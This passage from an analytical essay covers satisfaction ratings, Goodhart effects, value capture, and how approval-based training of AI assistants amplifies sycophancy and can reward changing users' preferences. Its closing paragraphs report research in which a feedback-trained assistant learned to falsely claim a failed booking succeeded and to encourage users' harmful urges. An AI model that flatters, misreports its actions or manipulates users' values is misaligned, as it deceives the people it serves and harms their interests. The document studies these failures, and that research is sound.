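The mortality studies are hard to interpret because patients aren't randomly assigned to levels of satisfaction. The US Air Force Academy offers a better test because it randomly assigns students to professors. Students in the same introductory course follow the same syllabus and sit the same exams, and many must then take more advanced courses that build on it. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compares professors' student ratings with how their students did in both the current course and later ones.

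Students of higher-rated professors did better in the current course, but the ratings poorly predicted how those students would do in later courses. A dean who kept only the best-liked professors would therefore be selecting for results in the current course, without knowing much about which professors prepared students for later ones. An AI company does something similar when it releases whichever version gets the highest ratings in an A/B test.

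Exam results were also a flawed measure of teaching. In mathematics, the professors whose students did best in the introductory course tended to have students who did worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students of more experienced and more senior professors did worse at first and better later. Carrell and West could not observe exactly what happened in each classroom, but one plausible explanation is that some professors taught closely to the exam while others spent time on ideas that would help students only in later courses.

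Adding a test may not fix the problem with satisfaction scores. In the first course, the ratings were consistent with the exam results, so a dean who compared them would have been reassured. The problem showed up only when students were measured a term or more later. Similarly, a vocabulary quiz at the end of each Spanish lesson might confirm that the learner's favourite assistant was the best, even if another would have left them better able to talk at lunch in the summer.

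A later study at Bocconi University in Milan, by Michela Braga, Marco Paccagnella and Michele Pellizzari, found a stronger version of the same result. Bocconi also assigned students to classes at random. Teachers whose students did better in later courses received lower ratings on average. Ratings also varied with the weather, which suggests that students were partly reporting how pleasant the experience had been.

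These are probably the best studies of whether people's satisfaction tracks how well someone has served them. They support the claim of poor service, since choosing teachers by their ratings would pick the wrong ones for later learning. They don't show displacement or erosion, because nobody asked the cadets whether they still wanted to become engineers, or whether an enjoyable calculus class had changed what they wanted from their education. The studies also compare professors within a university rather than universities that do and don't reward high ratings, so they don't show how much teachers change their methods to be liked.

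### Targets and easy cases

The clearest examples of that kind of change come from measures other than satisfaction. Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors tutored children who were behind at school. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test scores improved. An outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that everyone had agreed that the goal was a better score on that test, so they had done what they promised. Their reply illustrates Weber's point that calculation alone doesn't determine what purpose it should serve.

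Campbell also discusses an employment office where staff could raise their numbers without cheating. When managers judged them by how many people they interviewed, they held quick interviews that did little good. When managers counted how many people found jobs, staff concentrated on those easiest to place and neglected those who needed the most help. Campbell calls this "creaming", and law schools have done something similar to climb the rankings. Economists analyse such behaviour with the multitask model, in which rewards for measurable work draw effort away from work that isn't measured.

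Both cases involve displacement by the staff and poor service for the people they were supposed to help. Campbell makes a stronger claim about the US military in Vietnam, which began counting enemy bodies to get a more reliable casualty figure and then judged units by the count. He thinks that producing bodies became a goal alongside, or instead of, controlling territory, and he blames this for Lieutenant William Calley's part in the massacre of civilians at My Lai. He writes that Calley's goals "had been corrupted by the worship of a quantitative indicator". That would be erosion in someone subject to a measure. But Campbell gives no evidence about what Calley had valued before or what he was thinking that day, and a soldier can pursue a target under orders without coming to believe in it.

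Targets have a mixed record. In the early 2000s the English National Health Service set hospitals maximum waiting times, published their performance and threatened the jobs of managers who failed. In 2006, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood documented a good deal of gaming. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside to delay the start of the four-hour limit on emergency waits. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new appointments by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost vision as a result.

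Carol Propper and colleagues nevertheless found that the targets worked. Long waits for planned treatment fell more in England than in Scotland, which did not adopt the same regime. The researchers found no sign that hospitals had achieved this by neglecting less closely monitored care or by sending patients home in worse health. These findings are compatible with Bevan and Hood's. The targets seem to have improved the service for most patients, even though they did serious harm in particular hospitals, as they did to the patients in Bristol who lost vision.

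### When a measure helped

The English targets did so well partly because they measured something close to the patient's own goal: a shorter wait is a large part of what someone waiting for an operation wants. In Campbell's account of Soviet industry, by contrast, nail factories made the largest nails when planners judged them by total weight and the smallest when planners judged them by quantity. Neither measure had much to do with which nails builders needed. Even in England, the harm in Bristol came from a part of patients' care that the target left out.

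A single rating of an AI assistant's reply might reflect nearly all of what the user wants or very little of it. If someone asks for a birthday poem to make a friend laugh, their own enjoyment of the poem is a reasonable guide to whether the friend will laugh. How much they like one evening's reply is a much weaker guide when their goal is to learn a language over two years.

The larger the reward, the harder people will search for whatever the measure leaves out. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers were aiming at general competence, and the Texarkana contractors ruined theirs only because their pay depended on the scores. He expected opinion surveys to be corrupted too once they affected decisions, through campaigns telling people how to answer and something like ballot-box stuffing. Yet the English targets carried severe penalties and still shortened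 waits, so strong incentives aren't always harmful. They produce more of whatever the measure captures, along with more gaming of whatever it misses. Campbell recommended outside evaluators like those who caught the Texarkana contractors. Like many others, he also hoped that combining several imperfect indicators would help, though he noted that not everyone agreed.

It also matters whether raters can judge what they are rating. Hays makes a good case that patients are the best source on whether a doctor listened or explained things clearly. They are much less able to tell whether they needed a scan. A student can judge whether a lecture was easy to follow but can't yet know whether it will help with next year's engineering course. Similarly, someone learning Spanish can reliably report that an assistant was patient, or that its explanation of the two verbs made no sense, but not whether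 it was right to praise their sentence, because they probably don't know enough Spanish to judge the sentence themselves.

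## Can a measure change what people value?

The contractors in Texarkana taught to the test because their pay depended on it, and they may never have cared about the scores for their own sake. People can also come to care about a number that nobody pays them to raise. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with two friends and looked forward to operas, museums and slow dinners. The friends wore Fitbits, which count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it involved too few. They also cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

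### How a number takes over

Nguyen starts with a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. For example, someone who wants to be fit may have in mind a feeling of ease in their body that they would struggle to describe. The person then enters a setting that offers a simple, explicit version of the value, usually a number. Nguyen calls it *value capture* when that version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

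A number has an advantage in private reasoning because it is easy to understand, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. Like a game, it also gives people the pleasure of knowing exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing it. In public, a number makes justification easy because anyone can understand a step count, whereas most of us would struggle to explain why a sour cabbage casserole is so comforting on a bleak day.

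This clarity requires leaving out local detail, because institutions need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. Only people who knew the area could say how big a hide should be. Distant officials could manage acres much more easily, but an area in acres didn't show how many families the land could support.

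A person who adopts an institution's measure as a value therefore takes on a value designed for other people's purposes and stops adjusting it. Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks we find out which goals suit us by living with them and noticing whether we are absorbed or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs he could do with control, and came home from trips happy and rested.

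Value capture doesn't require deception. Nguyen points out that people choose the language app Duolingo because its points and levels keep them going. He objects that ready-made values tend to fit people badly, even when they adopt them willingly, but he accepts that adopting them is sometimes worthwhile. Value capture therefore overlaps with erosion but isn't the same thing. A learner who thought it over and was glad to live by the points might be captured, but their end would not have eroded.

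Nguyen also excludes measures that people use under reflective control. For example, someone uses a proxy sensibly if they aim for a daily step count, stop after a few months to ask whether they feel any better, and then keep, change or drop the target. Nguyen adds that many people have told him they began this way but found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

Capture can also be hard to detect by asking people what they value. In what Nguyen calls application capture, an academic still sincerely says they care about truth and understanding, but judges each article by how often others cite it. The Spanish learner might still talk about the partner's family while counting any week with seven completed lessons as a success. This is displacement if the learner, on noticing it, would go back to judging progress by how well they talk with the family at lunch. It is erosion if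 lessons have become what "talking with the family" means to them and they would not endorse that on reflection. In both cases, the learner would give the same answer to a survey that asked only what they valued.

### What the law school rankings show

Nguyen treats whether value capture exists as an empirical question. His main evidence is research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on the *U.S. News & World Report* law school rankings. In his summary of their book, *Engines of Anxiety*, applicants before the rankings read about schools, visited them and talked to people. Some schools specialized in academic research, some in corporate law and some in serving poor communities nearby, so choosing among them made applicants think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. After the rankings appeared, online discussions among applicants suggested that rank dominated the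 choice for most of them. Most schools gave up their distinctive missions and worked on what the ranking formula rewarded, chiefly new students' grades and test scores and graduates' employment.

The evidence about schools is mostly evidence about incentives. Espeland and Sauder (2009), in *Rating the Rankings*, write that most educators criticize the methods behind school rankings and resent their influence, but can't ignore how a change in rank affects applications and the opinions of alumni and employers. A dean who obeys a measure but resents it has not adopted it as a value. Nguyen agrees that perverse incentives could explain the schools' behaviour.

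Nguyen thinks the effect on students went deeper, because a majority seemed to care about rank itself. That is better evidence of changed values, but there are other possible explanations. Employers care about rank, so applicants who want good jobs have reason to care about it too. Online posts also show what people say to strangers, and rank is the easiest thing for strangers to compare. And the applicants before and after the rankings were different people. Showing erosion would have required following applicants who started with another aim, such as serving a poor neighbourhood, and finding that rank replaced it. Many applicants may have had no settled aim before they encountered the rankings. Nguyen still counts it as value capture when they adopt a ready-made value, but this isn't erosion because they had no earlier aim to lose.

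A ranking that carries no concrete reward can help separate values from incentives. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to rank countries by quality of life. The committee responsible published the ranking with a long report calling it a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to rise in the ranking, although no money or other concrete benefit depended on it. This suggests that a number can motivate people without being tied to a payment. But national prestige is a kind of reward, and a government's behaviour is weak evidence of what any official privately wants.

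### Who sees the assistant's score?

A Fitbit wearer can look at the step count all day, but the Spanish learner never sees the score that a preference model gave the warm reply to *soy aburrido*. The learner can't begin to care about a number they never see, so an essential step in Nguyen's argument is missing here. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which develops a questionnaire about whether an AI system seems to share its users' values, starts from the broader fact that users can't inspect a system's internal objectives and must judge it by its behaviour.

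The developer does see the satisfaction score, and so may be the first party whose values it captures. A team might begin with a rich idea of what helping someone means and end up calling a release a success because more people preferred its answers. In *Culture in the Code*, the anthropologist Sonja Schmer-Galunder (2026) finds three assumptions behind much work on AI: that developers can infer values from behaviour and quantify them, that the resulting numbers represent what matters, and that precisely defined values are suitable targets for optimization. A team that held these assumptions would see little reason to check its scores against anything else, and so would lack the reflective control that Nguyen describes.

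Schmer-Galunder's paper is a conceptual review and doesn't examine how companies decide what to release. OpenAI has said that less time in ChatGPT can be a sign that it worked, which suggests that people there sometimes question their own measures. Even if a developer were thoroughly captured by its measures, the immediate result for the learner would be poor service. The learner's end would change only through something that happened between the learner and the assistant.

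### Routes through the conversation

The assistant may supply the words in which people think about their goals. Suppose the learner asks for a study plan. The assistant has to write down an aim, and "reach intermediate level by June" is much easier to plan for than whatever the learner feels about the partner's mother. The learner may then adopt the phrase.

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people compared charts of the values they had reported with charts of the values a language model had inferred for them. They could also read the model's reasons for each score. The model's scores matched their own moderately well (a rank correlation of about 0.58), and 13 of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. The researchers report that the process reshaped how participants saw their values, but the interview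 was designed to make people examine themselves. A changed self-description may be a more accurate one, and it is not evidence that anyone went on to pursue different goals.

An assistant can also tailor its wording to one person and rewrite it when they object, which a ranking can't do, so Nguyen's complaint about ready-made values applies less strongly to assistants. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that assistants could lead people to drift from rich values toward thin objectives that are easy to optimize, but it also proposes assistants that would help people tell passing wants from lasting values.

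Repeated validation might also change what people value. The learner wants to speak with the family and also wants an easy evening. If the assistant responds to every skipped lesson with kind words about rest, and to every attempt at practice with a list of errors, it encourages the wish for an easy evening far more. The nearest evidence concerns opinions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite a randomized experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy issues. Like the evidence that social media feeds shift attitudes, this falls far short of showing that an assistant can change a goal someone has held for years.

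An assistant could change what users value through habituation, without expressing any view. After months of instant translation, a learner who once thought nothing of spending ten seconds to find a verb might find the delay unbearable. Keyun Ruan (2026) argues more generally in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an AI system can become highly effective at satisfying wants it helped to create, intensify or narrow. This is a theoretical warning, much like Weber's remark about entrepreneurs who awaken their customers' wants.

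People may also lose chances to revise a goal. If Millgram is right, they need to feel what it is like to live with that goal. A learner who mixes up the two verbs at lunch and makes everyone laugh finds out how much they mind. They might then practise twice as hard, or realize that they would rather play the cello. If the assistant writes every message, lunch goes smoothly and the learner doesn't find this out. But an assistant can also create such chances by making it easy to try a first lesson in several languages before choosing one.

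### Sour grapes

Philosophers have long discussed a similar process under the name of *adaptive preferences*, which are preferences that people form in response to what they can get. The best-known account is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour and that he never wanted them. Elster distinguishes this change, which the fox doesn't notice or direct, from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is available.

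Adaptation isn't always a loss. A dancer who comes to love teaching after an injury has adapted to what is possible, and few people would call that a mistake. In a 2009 article, Donald Bruckner defended many such preferences, provided the person endorses them on appropriate reflection. A similar test separates the learner who chose the cello from the one whose wish to speak Spanish faded.

A satisfaction signal can't show whether a person is satisfied because they got what they wanted or because they now want less. The fox, for example, would report being satisfied. The learner's case differs in that Spanish is still as attainable as before, but the assistant has offered an easier alternative, which could also make the learner want Spanish less.

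### When changing the user scores better

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this into a formal problem. Standard training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Their model lets the person's state of mind, $\theta_t$, change from one step to the next, partly because of what the AI does. If each step counts according to how the person judges it at the time, the system's total score is

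$$U = r(a_1;\theta_1) + r(a_2;\theta_2) + \dots + r(a_H;\theta_H),$$

where $r(a_t;\theta_t)$ is how a person in state of mind $\theta_t$ rates the AI's action $a_t$ and its result at step $t$, and $H$ is the number of steps. A system can raise this total by choosing better actions or by changing $\theta_t$, the standard of judgement.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates them the first time, so the system scores −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later showing at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the system breaks even at the second showing and is ahead by the third.

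The same thing can happen with much milder numbers. Suppose the Spanish learner rates an assistant out of 10 every week. An assistant that corrects mistakes gets a 6 each time, because lessons are useful but tiring. Another assistant translates everything and keeps suggesting that speaking Spanish hardly matters. The learner still wants to speak at first and gives it a 3 in each of the first two weeks, but stops caring by the third week and gives it a 9 from then on. We can add up ten weeks of ratings as the learner gave them, or as they would have been if the learner had held the original preferences throughout, or the later ones throughout. Suppose that with the later preferences, the learner would give the assistant that corrects mistakes only a 2.

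| Ten-week total | Ratings as given | By original preferences | By later preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that corrects | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Assistant that translates | 78 | 30 | 90 |

The translating assistant scores higher on the ratings the learner actually gave. The two assistants are level at 24 after four weeks, and translation gains three points in every later week. By the learner's original preferences, though, the translating assistant did half as well as the one that corrected the learner. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple setting in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average score available after the change is higher than the best available without it, the highest-scoring strategy over a long enough period is to change the person.

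Ordinary training on single replies doesn't count effects five weeks later, so it would not reward this strategy. But shortening the period doesn't fully solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues show that a system that ignores the future can favor clickbait, which gains a click now but loses trust later, when a system that looks further ahead would not. Flattery may work the same way. The way a company chooses between assistants can also lengthen the period again. If it released whichever assistant had the better ratings after ten weeks, it would choose the one that translates, though nobody had intended to change what learners want.

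We can't tell from the numbers alone that anything bad has happened. A teacher's pupil might find the first two weeks of poetry tedious and give them a 3, then fall in love with it and give every later week a 9. The totals would be identical, and most of us would call that good teaching. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose story can seem objectionable or welcome depending on what the two states of mind represent. Tomašev and colleagues cite a real case of welcome influence, in which short AI dialogues reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months.

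The examples also don't show how often any of this happens. Carroll and colleagues offer them as proof that a method can fail, and assume we know how a person's preferences would change. Nobody has measured whether using an assistant for a few months can move a real learner from one row of the table to the other.

### Holding people to their past

Scoring the assistant by the learner's original preferences would favour correction by 60 to 30. But the assistant would also keep proposing verb drills to the learner who talked it over with the partner and chose the cello, because Spanish was the goal on the first evening. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a man called Charlie approves of now. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

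Serving people's original preferences can even lead them into lives they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life. A system scored on how well it served that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count, including rules meant to limit the AI's influence. Each can lead to undesirable influence or make the system so cautious that it may do nothing useful.

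Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model lock-in across a population. Each simulated person has a personal assistant that builds up a picture of their values from the past and pulls them gently toward it. Meanwhile society changes, and people try to adapt. For one person and a steadily changing society, the person's values end up behind by the distance that society moves in

$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

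steps. Here $w$ is how readily the person learns from their surroundings, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls, and $\lambda$ is how quickly it updates its picture of them. With the paper's default values for simulations ($w = 0.05$ and $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$), the person is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull they would be 20 steps behind.

People in the model are also slow to notice. They use an assistant more when its picture of them matches their current values, so they keep using it heavily even when their values and that picture have fallen behind together. The paper calls this a trust trap, and shows that sycophancy makes it harder to escape by hiding any mismatch. In one simulation of a sudden social change, people with a weak pull recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull stayed badly out of step and kept using their assistants heavily.

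These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The assistant in the model can only pull people toward their past, so we should expect a stronger pull to leave them further behind. A real assistant might introduce people to ideas they would not otherwise meet. The model also measures success by how well people's values fit their surroundings, but a person might be glad to be 40 steps behind a society that was growing crueller. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a society's norms is sometimes a moral necessity.

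In the model, making the assistant update faster by raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 40 steps to 24. This would help the learner who chose the cello, because the verb drills would soon stop. But an assistant that updates faster will also be quicker to accept wants that it helped to produce. If a year of easy translation had worn away the other learner's wish to speak with the family, the assistant would update just as quickly and stop mentioning Spanish.

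## Why would training on approval depart from what users want?

In the examples from Carroll and colleagues, a system raised its ratings by changing the person who gave them. Ratings can also mislead when the person stays the same. Suppose the Spanish learner wants the same thing in June as in January and rates every reply honestly. Training on those ratings can still produce an assistant that helps them less than the one they started with. The models below explain why this happens. An assistant trained this way might also weaken the learner's wish to speak Spanish, but the models can't represent that because they treat people's wants as fixed.

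### Ten units of reassurance and correction

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. One example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking so they could drill whatever the tests covered. Both can happen in the model, because a bonus affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

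To apply the idea to an assistant, suppose, with invented numbers, that each answer to the learner has ten units of space, which the assistant divides between reassurance, $a$, and correction, $c$. The learner's rating is $2\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{c}$, while the answer's value to them is $\sqrt{a}+2\sqrt{c}$. The square roots give both diminishing returns, so the first kind sentence matters more than the fifth. Reassurance and correction both raise the rating and help the learner, but the rating gives correction less weight than reassurance, while the value gives it more.

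| Reassurance | Correction | Rating | Value to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.66 | 7.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 2 | 7.07 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.32 | 3.16 |

An assistant that only corrects is rather grim, so the first two units of reassurance improve both the rating and the value to the learner. After that, the rating keeps rising while the value falls. At 6.4 units the value is back to its starting level. Going from there to eight units, where the rating peaks, adds only 0.11 to the rating but takes the value to 0.67 below what it was with no reassurance. A company that had watched only the first two units would have good evidence that ratings track value, which is usually how people fail to anticipate Goodhart's law.

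The example makes three assumptions. The first is that an answer has a fixed length, so more reassurance means less correction. If the assistant could write a longer answer without burdening the reader, it could add reassurance without cutting correction. Some sentences can also both reassure and correct, such as a friendly explanation of the two verbs. The second assumption is that the learner undervalues correction when rating answers. If the learner gave it its proper weight, the highest-rated answer would also be the most valuable. The third is that the company maximizes the rating. If it had stopped at two units, using ratings would have helped the learner.

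Holmstrom and Milgrom give a general condition for when rewarding the measured task helps. The best bonus for it has the same sign as

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction, which depends on the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. When the tasks compete, the fraction is positive and the best bonus shrinks, sometimes to zero or below. When doing one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the best bonus grows. In the ten-unit example, each unit of reassurance displaces one unit of correction. At two units of reassurance, a little more of either is worth the same to the learner, so rewarding reassurance beyond that point harms the learner.

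Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. This holds only if the contractor is willing to do some good work without a bonus.

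The nearest equivalent for an assistant would be to give every answer the same reward, which would leave the model as it was before this stage of training. That is possible, since a model that has learned from good examples is already fairly helpful. But in the ten-unit example, the company would lose the gain from the first two units of reassurance. Another of their remedies is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers. That seems hard to do here, because a single reply to *soy aburrido* has to be both kind and correct.

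### When the reward leaves something out

The learner's rating gave some weight to correction. If it gave none, the highest-rated answer would be ten units of reassurance, and its value to the learner would be 3.16, half of what they started with.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about $L$ features of the world and a machine whose reward covers only $J$ of them, where $J$ is smaller than $L$. Resources are limited, and the machine keeps changing the world to increase the reward while nobody stops it or changes the reward. They prove that if this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level, because the machine could turn anything left of it into more reward.

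The lowest possible level might still be tolerable. A stronger theorem gives two conditions under which the person ends up below any given level of well-being. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states that are at least as good as any given level must be closed and bounded.) This can hold when each extra amount of something matters less and less relative to the resources it takes. The second is that at least one omitted feature can become bad enough to bring well-being below that level. In the ten-unit example, correction can't fall below zero, which limits the damage. Well-being could fall much further if the assistant could also start teaching wrong Spanish because learners found it easier.

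Where the conditions hold, choosing the rewarded features better doesn't prevent the eventual loss as long as any feature is left out. The theorem concerns optimization without end, and doesn't establish how soon the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system that has four aims, two of which its designers reward. Whichever two they pick, people benefit at first, then the benefit levels off and falls, and they finish worse off than they began.

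Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. If the machine keeps every feature the reward omits unchanged, any gain in reward is a real gain, but someone has to know what those features are. Alternatively, people can keep revising the reward to cover whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if each step between revisions is small and the machine gives up omitted features only to get more of the rewarded ones. AI companies revise their rewards between releases, but the steps may not be small enough if harm to learners takes months to show.

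### How a slight preference becomes a strong tendency

In practice, developers don't let training chase the reward without restraint. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For a request $x$, the standard objective is to choose the probabilities $\pi$ of the possible answers $y$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

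The first term is the average reward. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, to compare the new model with the starting one. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and so more pressure to earn reward. The solution is

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)},$$

where $Z_x(\beta)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal training therefore takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

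Suppose the starting model praises *soy aburrido* 20% of the time and corrects it 80%, and that 60% of raters prefer the praise. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to fit preferences, converts that 60–40 split into a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. Each unit of $\beta$ then multiplies the odds of praise by 1.5.

| Pressure, $\beta$ | Praise if 60% of raters prefer it | Praise if 60% prefer correction |
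|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Training turns a modest majority preference among raters into something the assistant almost always does. The penalty slows this down but doesn't reverse it, and nothing in the formula makes it stop where the learner would be best served. In the right-hand column, where raters lean slightly towards correction, the same process makes the assistant more honest as the pressure increases.

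Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn this into a set of theorems about RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. They define sycophancy as the probability of agreeing with a false belief that the user has signalled. It rises exactly when agreement goes together with the exponential weight $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's answers. Under light pressure, if the starting model agrees with probability $p$, the change is approximately

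$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}),$$

where the bars denote average rewards. In the example this predicts a rise of 6.5 percentage points at $\beta=1$, and the exact figure is 7.3. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that a model which hardly ever agrees with the mistake will change little. Under heavy pressure averages are no longer a safe guide, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can dominate even if correction scores better on average.

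The theorems also trace the reward gap back to the raters. Its direction depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, taken over pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. The reward can therefore lean towards correction even if most raters prefer agreement in most pairs. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine out of ten pairs, but only 5% do in the tenth, where it is outrageous, the strong objection in that pair outweighs the slight preference in the other nine, and the reward leans towards correction. These results assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization, so they describe an underlying tendency rather than what any particular training run will do.

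Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available preference models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and selected the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, generating more replies to choose from increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

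The paper proposes a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is

$$\lambda^*(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m^1_\beta(x)}{m^0_\beta(x)}\right\},$$

where $m^1_\beta$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's agreeing answers and $m^0_\beta$ is the same average among its correcting ones. In the Spanish example this comes to 0.405, which cancels the raters' lean exactly and keeps praise at 20%. Where correction already scores better, the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, this method gives the closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

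The penalty only stops sycophancy from rising, so the learner would still get false praise one time in five. It also requires developers to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably. An answer can agree subtly through what it emphasizes, and a model trained with the penalty may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The paper doesn't test the minimal penalty on a trained model, though it cites earlier experiments in which a cruder version reduced sycophancy.

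### How much comes from approval?

The solution to the standard objective reweights the starting model's probabilities, so what that model already does matters a great deal. Researchers have often assumed that sycophancy comes mainly from training on preferences. In an early test of this assumption, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) optimized answers against the preference model used for Claude 2, and some forms of sycophancy increased while others decreased.

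*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three families of small open models through every published stage of training. By the end of supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, each already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Supervised training raised scores far more than preference training did on a test of advice that measures, among other things, whether a model validates users and accepts their framing. OLMo 3 scored 53% before supervised training, 84% after it and 88% after preference training. Its agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% in a later stage that based rewards on checkable answers, so a model can become more agreeable without being rewarded for approval.

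Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, find that when sycophancy arises in training depends on how it is defined. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every model that had only been pre-trained already gave weight to a claim in the question, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. But when a user objected to an answer without giving a reason or an alternative, those models mostly kept their answer. All the versions with further training abandoned their answers more often, however certain they had been.

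This seems at odds with one of the tests by Yang and colleagues, in which pre-trained models gave in to objections more than versions of the same models with further training. But the objections in that test came with arguments and citations, so the pre-trained models may have been responding to new claims in the text. Giving in to displeasure alone is more worrying for the learner, who might say "I thought that was right" and get an apology instead of the correct verb.

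Human preferences favour agreement only weakly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of comparisons between answers. In the collection with the strongest lean towards agreement, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. In the collection with the weakest lean, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The lean was often largest when agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

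These findings weaken the claim that approval is the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. They are consistent with the theorems, under which preference training should sometimes raise sycophancy and sometimes lower it. They also mean that a company would not get a frank assistant by dropping user ratings alone.

### Training on users' own reactions

The comparisons in those studies mostly came from datasets built for training or ranking models. Fewer experiments use reactions that people leave during ordinary use, such as the thumbs ratings that OpenAI added to its April 2025 update of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports one such experiment. The researchers trained a model to predict which messages would get a "Love" reaction, used its predictions as part of the reward, and compared three versions of an assistant in a live A/B test with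 at least a million prompts per version. Users left more Love reactions when the reward gave more weight to the predictions. The change seemed to affect mainly the assistant's personality, but the version with the most weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to respond warmly to a goodbye.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model on ratings from another model that played the users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated user could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it. The assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by casting doubt on the weather. In another setting, users asked for support with harmful urges such as drug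 use, and the assistant learned to encourage those urges.

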